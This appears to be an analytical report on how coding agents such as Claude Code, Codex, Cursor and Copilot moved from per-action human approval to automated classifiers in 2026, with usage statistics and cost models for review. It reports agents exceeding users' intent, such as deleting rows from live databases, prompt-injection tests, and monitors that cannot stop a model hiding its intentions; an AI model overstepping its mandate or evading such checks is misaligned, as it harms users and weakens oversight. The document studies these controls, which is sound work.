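By Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, saving human time is worth more as agents get faster, and the production model makes it possible to say by how much. Suppose a team halves the human effort that each change needs at some stage. In the model this is equivalent to doubling the staff there. With the fitted parameters, and output measured relative to a team with no AI, the results are:

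| Code arriving | Output, human effort as before | Output, half the effort per change | Gain from halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.00 | 1.09 | 9% |
| Doubled | 1.43 | 2.00 | 40% |
| Ten times as much | 1.59 | 3.15 | 99% |

Once agents write ten times as much code, halving the effort of the human check that follows doubles output. Before AI, the same change would hardly have been worth an argument with the security team. Every improvement in the agents therefore strengthens the case for removing the next human check, even if the check itself has not changed.

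Chen and Stratton's simulations support the same conclusion. Woodruff reports that in the November version, software output rises 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff expects every finance director to ask why review is so slow. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, suggests using AI to cut the red tape around approvals, among other uses.

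A team can halve the effort it spends reviewing each change by getting agents to submit smaller, better-tested changes, or by reading the changes half as carefully. Both shorten the time to approval, and both count equally in the model because it has no term for defects. Automated tests can't fully replace a human reader either. METR (2025) had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now a very old model, attempt real issues from open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of the issues, but when METR's researchers read 15 of its submissions, they found none fit to merge as it stood. Current models do much better, but passing the tests still doesn't show that other people can maintain the code.

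The same bottleneck supports the opposite conclusion, that developers lose little by withholding autonomy. If a cautious developer's agent doubles its customers' code, a rival's less restricted agent multiplies its customers' code by ten, and review stays as it is, the rival's customers get 11 percent more output at the next stage and only about 1 percent more releases. A buyer who looks at finished software has little reason to switch. Human review also grows slowly, because it depends on people who know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, 83 percent of reviews came from someone already familiar with the part in question.

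These two conclusions concern different restrictions. Because of the cap, firms lose little by limiting what an agent does while writing code, as long as people still review the result. They lose a lot by keeping the review, because of the rising payoff. But both restrictions take up engineers' time, and the engineer approving an agent's commands often has colleagues waiting for a review. Dropping the permission prompts frees that engineer to work through the review queue, which gives firms a reason to drop them even when they have no use for more code. Labour shifted into review at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, which suggests that this time is valuable. Through August 2026, those firms had responded to the pressure by reviewing more.

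Some of the limit may remain even if developers remove every human check they can. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings went from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no attention left for them, and the data don't show which. If attention is the limit, approving code faster would only create more apps competing for it. The finding doesn't extend to software that companies write for their own use, which can save money without anyone having to find it in an app store.

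## Usage records from Codex and Claude: how far work has moved from assisted to delegated

The gain from an agent depends on how much work people hand to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied this in their own usage records, and their findings differ in large part because they counted different things. OpenAI's staff have almost entirely switched from chat to an agent, and its customers are moving the same way. Anthropic found in early 2026 that its long-standing users delegated less than newcomers did.

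### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

Codex, OpenAI's agent, began in April 2025 as a programming tool, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared its use with that of ChatGPT in three groups: individuals on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own employees. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

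One of their measures is the share of output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. By 11 June the groups differed enormously:

| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
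| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The shift to delegated work looks much larger when measured in tokens than in users. In organisations, 17.3 percent of users produced 63.3 percent of the tokens through Codex, so each of them generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. For individuals, the ratio is at least 20. An agent fixing a bug writes commands, code and notes to itself over many steps, and one such job can use more tokens than dozens of chat answers, so token shares overstate how much of people's work has moved to agents.

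The same problem appears within a single profession. Codex produced 88.3 percent of all tokens generated by engineers at client organisations, but only 26.8 percent of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 percent. In both professions, a few people delegate heavily, while most have hardly started to do so.

Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI's employees as a preview of other workplaces but warn that they are not typical, because they know the models well and can use as much AI as they like. OpenAI's engineers had moved more than half their AI use to Codex by January 2026, when its legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In those two departments, Codex's share of AI use rose to about 20 percent by early April and then to about 75 percent within a month. The company was running training sessions and promoting Codex across departments at the time,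 so it is hard to say how much of the increase reflected employees' own preferences. A firm that pays for its tokens would probably make this shift more slowly.

Across Codex as a whole, only 60.3 percent of turns used any tool in the week before 11 June, where a turn is one message from the user and everything the AI does in response. Many of the other turns were presumably ordinary questions and answers. Even a share of 99.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's staff delegate nearly everything.

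Running several agents at once is a better sign of delegation, because nobody can follow five of them closely. At some point that week, 28.6 percent of OpenAI's staff had five or more running. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That total had risen by nearly 88 percent since 7 April. Outside the company, running times at the 99th percentile also rose by about 25 percent in organisations and 50 percent among individuals, but from a much lower level.

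None of these measures records permission prompts. An employee with five agents may have approved every command or none, so the Codex data are direct evidence about delegation but only indirect evidence about autonomy.

### Requests for a day's work

The paper reports that individual Codex users are handing over larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of them sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6 percent did, a twelvefold rise. The abstract gives the rise as "nearly tenfold", counting from the start of the year. The share who sent at least one request worth an hour of human work rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

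OpenAI estimated the length of these tasks rather than timing them. It had gpt-5-mini, one of its smaller models, read the conversations and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI, ignoring waiting time and the agent's own running time. The sample was 0.1 percent of the individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data, and it included no business customers.

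To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues gave the model 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. But contestants solve these problems in minutes or at most a few hours, so the check is only weak evidence that the estimates are reliable around the eight-hour line.

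The number of users who send at least one large request can also rise because people send more requests, even if those requests are no more ambitious. Suppose the model consistently rates one request in 200 at over eight hours. A user who sends 4 requests in a month has a 2 percent chance of sending at least one that large, while a user who sends 59 has a 26 percent chance. Requests per user would have had to rise about fourteenfold to explain the whole increase, which is unlikely in five months, but a smaller rise could explain some of it. The share of all requests that are this large would be a better measure.

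The estimates also describe what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded. Despite these limitations, the direction is believable. The first message of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, as we would expect if people hand over most of a job at the start and then send corrections.

### Approving and interrupting Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study covers permission and also measures how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

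The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the new users who doubled Claude Code's user base between January and mid-February may have changed the mix of turns, and that people went from hobby projects over the holidays back to narrower tasks at work.

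Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run on full auto-approve, with no permission prompts, in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to users switching from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

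Auto-approval may have increased partly because Claude Code asked for approval by default (Anthropic has since changed this) and some people took a while to turn that off. Selection probably matters too. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been inclined to auto-approve from the start.

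Interruptions replace only a small part of the checking that approvals provided. If each turn contains 20 actions, a user who approves every action makes 20 decisions per turn, while a user on auto-approve who interrupts 9 percent of turns steps in about once every 220 actions. Some of those interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 32 percent were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user had enough help to continue alone. The records don't show when a user watches closely and finds nothing wrong, so the interruption rate may understate actual oversight.

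Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, behind 35 percent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

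In the study, humans were less involved in harder tasks. In software that customers build on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets programs call the model directly, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement. On highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, it was 67 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

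### The claimed overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but aren't given. As evidence, it cites the steady growth of the longest turns and its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

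The staff figures are weak evidence for an overhang. Better models would produce both changes, and people who intervene less as the models improve are keeping up with what those models can do. Evidence of an overhang would have to include cases in which users held Claude back when it would have succeeded on its own.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns with an estimate by METR, the evaluation group that ran the developer trials. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the model ran, so the sevenfold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. In the Perplexity study, 26 minutes of running time corresponded to an estimated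 269 minutes of human work. At that rate, a 42-minute turn would do about seven hours of human work, more than METR's five. If the estimate of human time were a fifth as long, the turn would do about an hour and a half. Whether the longest turns fall short of METR's figure therefore depends on a conversion rate that nobody knows well. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but in its main text it still takes them together as a sign that practice lags behind capability.

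The two numbers differ in other ways. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas a Claude Code turn ends whenever Claude asks a question. A 50 percent success rate is also too low to justify leaving an agent unsupervised on important work. And most turns are short because most requests are for small tasks, such as renaming a variable, that don't need five hours of autonomy.

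The Codex data give better support for the idea of unused capacity. Johnston and colleagues argue that if the model's ability were all that mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. Yet most of OpenAI's staff run agents in parallel, while about two thirds of outside users never do. OpenAI's staff have unusual jobs, so some of this gap would remain under any conditions. Outside users could plausibly delegate more than they do, but the Codex data don't show whether they could safely supervise less.

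*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that employees spent about 22 percent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. Together, these figures imply about 27 hours of agent work for each hour of managing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

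The six-to-one ratio is a poor measure of who does the work, because an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of an employee's time. Waiting time matters more, because Amdahl's law implies that when most delays come from people, each permission prompt Anthropic removes speeds up the work more than it would have a year earlier. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report, since Anthropic was then expected to list its shares within weeks.

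### Chat users who delegate less

The Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, shows no such rapid shift towards delegation in chat. The table below gives the shares of augmentation (roughly, assisted work) and automation (roughly, delegated work) on Claude.ai, the company's chat product. The August row is calculated from changes reported in the January 2026 edition.

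| Data from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

Automation led in chat in only one period, August 2025. Appel and colleagues found that it also made up 77 percent of business use through the API at that time. Anthropic thought automation's rise in chat might be explained by better models and by users becoming more familiar with them. Automation had lost its lead by November, and in the meantime Anthropic had also changed the product, for example by letting Claude create files.

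Two further results in the March 2026 edition, which uses data from February, seem to contradict the trend at OpenAI. Automation fell sharply in the API records. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were also less likely than newer users to give Claude a task with minimal back-and-forth, doing so in 29.4 percent of conversations compared with 38.1 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that this counts against its earlier hypothesis that experienced users would automate more.

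The newer users were an unusual group because the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The personal share of conversations had also risen from 35 to 42 percent since November, and simple requests, such as asking for a sports score, need no back-and-forth. The long-standing users were the ones who liked Claude enough to stay. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, and a gap of about 3 points remained when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. Anthropic didn't report a similar comparison for delegation, so the difference in delegation may largely reflect what people were asking for.

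The fall in API automation is harder to interpret because the mix of records changed. Anthropic notes that Claude Code had grown to a large part of the API sample. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many smaller calls to the model, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task.

An invented example shows how this could lower the automation share without anybody delegating less. Suppose that 77 of 100 API records count as automation. Programmers then move 20 tasks from chat to Claude Code and delegate 12 of them, up from 9. If each task produces one record, automation's share of the API becomes 89 out of 120, or 74 percent. If Claude Code instead splits each task into ten calls, each recorded separately with its task's label, the share becomes 197 out of 300, or 66 percent. That is 11 points below the original share, even though programmers delegate more tasks than before.

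This requires Claude Code sessions to be less automated than the rest of the API's traffic, which is plausible because the rest includes customer-service systems and other programs that run with little human input. But splitting sessions into single calls could also raise the automated share, because a call seen without the rest of its session may look like a bare instruction.

PPC Land attributes the fall in API automation to a shift in how workflows are classified, but gives no figure. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the fall comes from Claude Code. Its report mentions the splitting of tasks to explain why API use did not become more concentrated in a few tasks, rather than to explain the fall. The same report describes programming as moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows. The fall is therefore poor evidence that people were taking work back from agents, though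 some of it may be real.

### The same task in a different product

The June 2026 edition of the index offers a better comparison because it covers the same kinds of output in different products. A classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output. For scripts and snippets of code, the gap was 0.53 points.

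Anthropic found that about two thirds of the overall gap comes from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. Blog posts, for example, take far fewer rounds there. The remaining third comes from people producing different things in Claude Code.

Better models are not the main reason for the gap. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's most capable model line at the time, in 54 percent of sessions, compared with 10 percent in chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic looked only at work done by Sonnet, a cheaper line, Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead. The average rating in chat rose only from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026, although Anthropic released a new Opus model in that time.

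In chat, a programmer pastes in code, copies the answer into a file, runs it and pastes the error message back. Claude Code does all this itself, so even with the same model, the programmer has fewer occasions to say anything and Claude makes more of the small decisions.

Different people use each product, so the comparison does not completely isolate the product's effect. Someone who opens Claude Code may have already decided to hand over a whole job. In the matched Perplexity requests, where the same person used both products, people sent more messages to the agent than to the search engine, so an agent doesn't necessarily reduce how often a person steps in. But Anthropic's comparison group includes Cowork, also an agent, so the difference between Claude Code and plain chat is probably larger than 0.37.

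The June results suggest how the earlier findings could all be true. As people gain experience, they may move the jobs that are easy to delegate to Claude Code and keep chat for work that needs discussion. Their chat records would then show less delegation, even if they delegated more overall. The findings also use different measures. A programmer who turns on auto-approve and then sends fifteen suggestions for improving the result has given the agent a lot of freedom, but the Economic Index might well count the session as augmentation.

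Claude Code sessions aren't all delegated programming, either. A separate Anthropic report covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In 14 percent of them, people were planning or exploring, and another 13 percent produced analysis or prose. The people planning or exploring may have been using an agent much as others use chat.

The Sonnet comparison is encouraging for a developer who wants to limit autonomy, because it suggests that changing the product can lower autonomy without changing the model. But it also means that a company with a weaker model can offer more autonomy than a cautious rival by building a product that requires less user input.

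The June edition was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when Anthropic's index page listed 26 June as its last update. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, draws on interviews at 58 companies instead of usage records. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This fits the large gap between OpenAI's staff and its customers, since access to an agent doesn't by itself change how an office works.

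### How delegation raises sales

OpenAI and Anthropic both profit when customers delegate, and both rely on their own models to classify the usage records. Two of the Codex paper's outside academics, Holtz and Tambe, worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

Anthropic's June data show part of the link between autonomy and revenue. The types of output for which Claude had more autonomy tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68 in chat and Cowork. In work-related conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation took about a fifth as many. API customers pay by the token, so at the same price per token an app brings in at least 15 times as much as an explanation. Opus also costs more per token than Anthropic's smaller models, and Claude Code sessions use it far more often.

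The correlation is across types of output, so it doesn't establish that delegating more of a given task uses more tokens. Apps, for example, are long and also leave many choices open. Token use can also rise with human involvement. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Under a fixed monthly subscription, extra tokens cost the seller money unless they push the customer to a more expensive plan.

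Permission prompts affect revenue by limiting how many agents one person can run. An agent that asks before each command uses about as many tokens per task as one that doesn't. But if each approval takes 30 seconds and each agent needs one every minute, a user can run at most two agents at once. If each agent needs one every ten minutes, the same user can run 20, and the token bill could be ten times as high. A seller that charges by the token therefore has a reason to reduce prompts even when customers don't complain about them.

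Customers may not need much persuading to delegate work to AI. Anthropic surveyed its users in the spring of 2026 and linked about 9,700 of the responses to usage records. Those who delegated the largest share of their sessions were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job security. They reported learning as much from their work with AI as other users did. People who were already enthusiastic about AI may simply delegate more, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude.

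A company that sells AI agents doesn't always benefit from reporting high figures for delegation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January edition of the index as good news because AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. That finding is convenient for a company whose products many people fear will replace them. Anthropic also published the results on long-standing users, which contradicted its prediction.

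The conflict of interest matters most where Anthropic uses its autonomy study to advise against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data show experienced users abandoning these approvals, but Anthropic did not compare how often things went wrong in sessions with and without them. A regulator would need that comparison before accepting the advice.

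## How coding agents stopped asking for approval

Anthropic advised against mandatory approvals in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic changed that default in August and published a comparison of human approval with an automatic check to justify the change.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) grades coding agents from 0 to 5 by what a person still approves. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. The main coding agents all made it easier to move from level 3 to level 4 during 2026, and two made an automatic check the default.

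### From a prompt per action to auto mode

Until March 2026, Claude Code users who wanted fewer permission prompts had two main alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, or turn off permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, and turning off the checks as unsafe in most situations.

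Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team customers on 24 March and opened it to everyone on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 7 August it announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in at that point, which gave their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. The setting where users review each action is now called Manual, though it is still "default" in configuration files.

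In auto mode, the agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check, since developers can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a second model called the classifier. A fast first pass answers only yes or no, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower pass reasons about that action and makes the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

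When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

### Whether rivals moved together

In early 2026 OpenAI's Codex already asked for approval less often than Claude Code did. By default it can edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, and it asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. Until April 2026 the main alternative was Full Access, which removes both the boundary and the prompts. OpenAI then added Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a separate agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the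 effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the boundary and 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user only 3 times.

On 7 August, the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI reduced the setup for Auto-review to a single command-line option, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). On 20 August it retired a policy that required approval for every command that changed anything, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). But it kept its default. In September, *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, still advised people to start with "Ask for approval", and desktop users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it.

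Cursor changed its default before Anthropic did. The changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that the company closed its "Ask Every Time" setting to new users on 22 May 2026 and introduced its own Auto-review as the recommended default a week later. Users who want a prompt for every action can still leave their list of pre-approved actions empty. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Auto-review interrupts the user in only about 7 percent of the chats that use it.

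Cursor also pushed existing users towards the new mode. A user named Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that permission prompts now included a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review", and that approving one command with the box ticked changed the setting for all later ones. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and conceded that consent wasn't clear enough. Someone who approves prompts without reading them would have turned most of them off without noticing.

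GitHub's Copilot followed a similar path, but its looser settings rely on the agent's own judgement. GitHub (2025) introduced an agent that ran terminal commands "with your permission". In March 2026 it added a chat command that approves everything automatically (GitHub, 2026). Later that month it added a menu with three approval levels: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. GitHub (2026) says that under Autopilot, agents approve their own actions and continue until the task is complete. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tested the default level, the agent stopped for approval 9 times in one test and 13 in another.

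Microsoft announced in *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) that Autopilot was "enabled by default" from 10 June. A separate setting determines the permission level for new chats, so "enabled" seems to mean that the option now appears in the menu without further setup. A week later, GitHub announced in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) that companies could stop their staff from skipping approval prompts.

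| Product | New alternative to prompts in 2026 | Latest documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, 24 March | Auto mode, from 14 August (individual and Team plans) |
| Codex | Auto-review, late April | Ask at the workspace boundary (September) |
| Cursor | Auto-review, 29 May | Auto-review, from 29 May |
| Copilot in VS Code | Autopilot, March | Ask where settings require it (May) |

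Within three months, all four products added a way to work with few or no approval prompts, but only two changed the default for new users. Competition could explain the timing, but so could a common cause, since all four companies had users who were tired of prompts, and models had become good and cheap enough to review actions. OpenAI had less to gain from a new default, because in its example 93 percent of actions already ran without a prompt.

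Competition seems to have forced companies to offer the looser setting rather than impose it. A strict default that users can change in a minute loses few customers, but it also protects few of them.

### Prompts that users had already silenced

By the time Anthropic changed the default, many users had stopped relying on approval prompts. Users approved 97 percent of them, up from the 93 percent Anthropic reported in March. About 62 percent of users had ever turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with checks off. In June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules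 among OpenAI's staff.

These figures fit the earlier finding that experienced users auto-approve more often, but the 62 percent may include people who turned off prompts for one routine command as well as people who wanted no more prompts at all. The 25 percent is stronger evidence because nobody reviewed individual actions in those sessions.

The approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. To detect inattention, someone has to show people a dangerous request and see whether they approve it.

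Anthropic reports that users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of plans, which are descriptions of the work Claude proposes to do that users can accept or send back before it starts. The higher rate shows that people read some of what an agent shows them. But users often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. It suggests that people pay attention when they have a real choice to make and when one decision settles a lot of work, neither of which is true of a permission prompt for the thirtieth test run.

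Auto mode adds a safeguard for users who had turned off all checks, but removes one for users who still read each prompt. The new default mostly affected people who had never changed the setting and so still saw prompts. Users who had chosen another default, including those who had turned off all checks and had the most to gain in safety, would at most be asked once whether they wanted to switch.

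### Human reviewers and the classifier on the same commands

To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.) The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. From the totals that Anthropic published, the results break down as follows:

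| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5 percent. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

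The study may understate how careful developers are with their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. But the testers could also have been more careful than usual, because they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and every session contained a dangerous command. A real developer may go for months without meeting one. Even if developers at work caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch 41 percent, less than half the share that auto mode catches.

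The type of danger matters more. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. Anthropic's March test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An attentive user is well placed to catch this kind of mistake, because users know what they meant. Anthropic wrote in March that for people who review every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

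Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

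This comparison is less informative than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and the percentages refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Then 63 sessions per million would be seriously harmful with manual approval and 72 per million in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to calculate the actual figures.

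Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with the checks off, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all the resistance came from the models rather than the checks. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

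Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research, and the company benefits if customers accept fewer prompts. OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions. Neither company has published an independent replication of the comparison with human reviewers. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points in the experiment is too large to explain by the choice of testers alone.

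The productivity evidence is thinner. Anthropic reports that adopters of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. But they chose the mode, and people with a lot of work suitable for an agent had the most reason to choose it. The studies of coding agents also found that extra pull requests lead to far fewer extra releases. The gain is easiest to believe for work that would be impossible with manual approval. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests to review in the morning. If every command needed approval, those agents would soon stop because no engineer would be there to give it.

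### What an inattentive reviewer is worth

The review-cost formula used earlier assumed that review catches all harm. Suppose instead that it catches a share q. Leaving an action unreviewed costs its expected harm, h. Reviewing it costs c and still leaves (1 − q)h, the harm that gets past the reviewer. If errors don't propagate, review pays only when

c + (1 − q)h < h, which simplifies to qh > c.

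The harm per action must therefore exceed c/q. For a perfect reviewer that is simply c. At q = 0.136 it is c/0.136, or 7.4 times the cost of the review. With the 75 cents per approval from the earlier example (30 seconds of an engineer's time), the thresholds are:

| Reviewer | Share of harm caught | Expected harm per action at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | $0.75 |
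| Tester early in a session | 17% | $4.41 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $5.51 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $15.00 |
| Average tester, in addition to auto mode | 0.57% | about $132 |

The last row comes from the six commands, out of 1,053, that a tester refused and auto mode allowed. Asking a person to approve every action on top of auto mode would rarely be worthwhile, but it can make sense for the most dangerous actions. If a change to a live database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200,000 of damage, its expected harm is $200, which is above the threshold. Requiring approval in such cases is consistent with Anthropic's advice about production systems. An engineer who is alert to that risk will also catch more than the average tester did.

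If errors propagate at rate b, a firm minimizes its costs by leaving a share (c − qh)/(2bh) of actions unreviewed. In the earlier example, with c = 1, b = 1.5 and h = 1.2, a firm with perfect reviewers (q = 1) should review everything. If q is 0.136, it should leave 23 percent unreviewed.

These thresholds assume that an inattentive approval takes as long as a careful one. If someone clicks after three seconds, the approval costs only 7.5 cents in labour, and at q = 0.136 it is worth that cost once the expected harm exceeds 55 cents. The larger expense is that the agent is idle while it waits for the click. Reading more carefully would raise q but wouldn't shorten that wait.

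### Skills that tell agents not to ask

Besides users and vendors, the people who write "skills" can loosen approval requirements. Skills are reusable packages of written instructions that many agents load for tasks such as publishing a release. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (October 2026), Sanko and Tian searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories for lines that reduce human control, such as instructions to go ahead without confirmation or to keep working without stopping.

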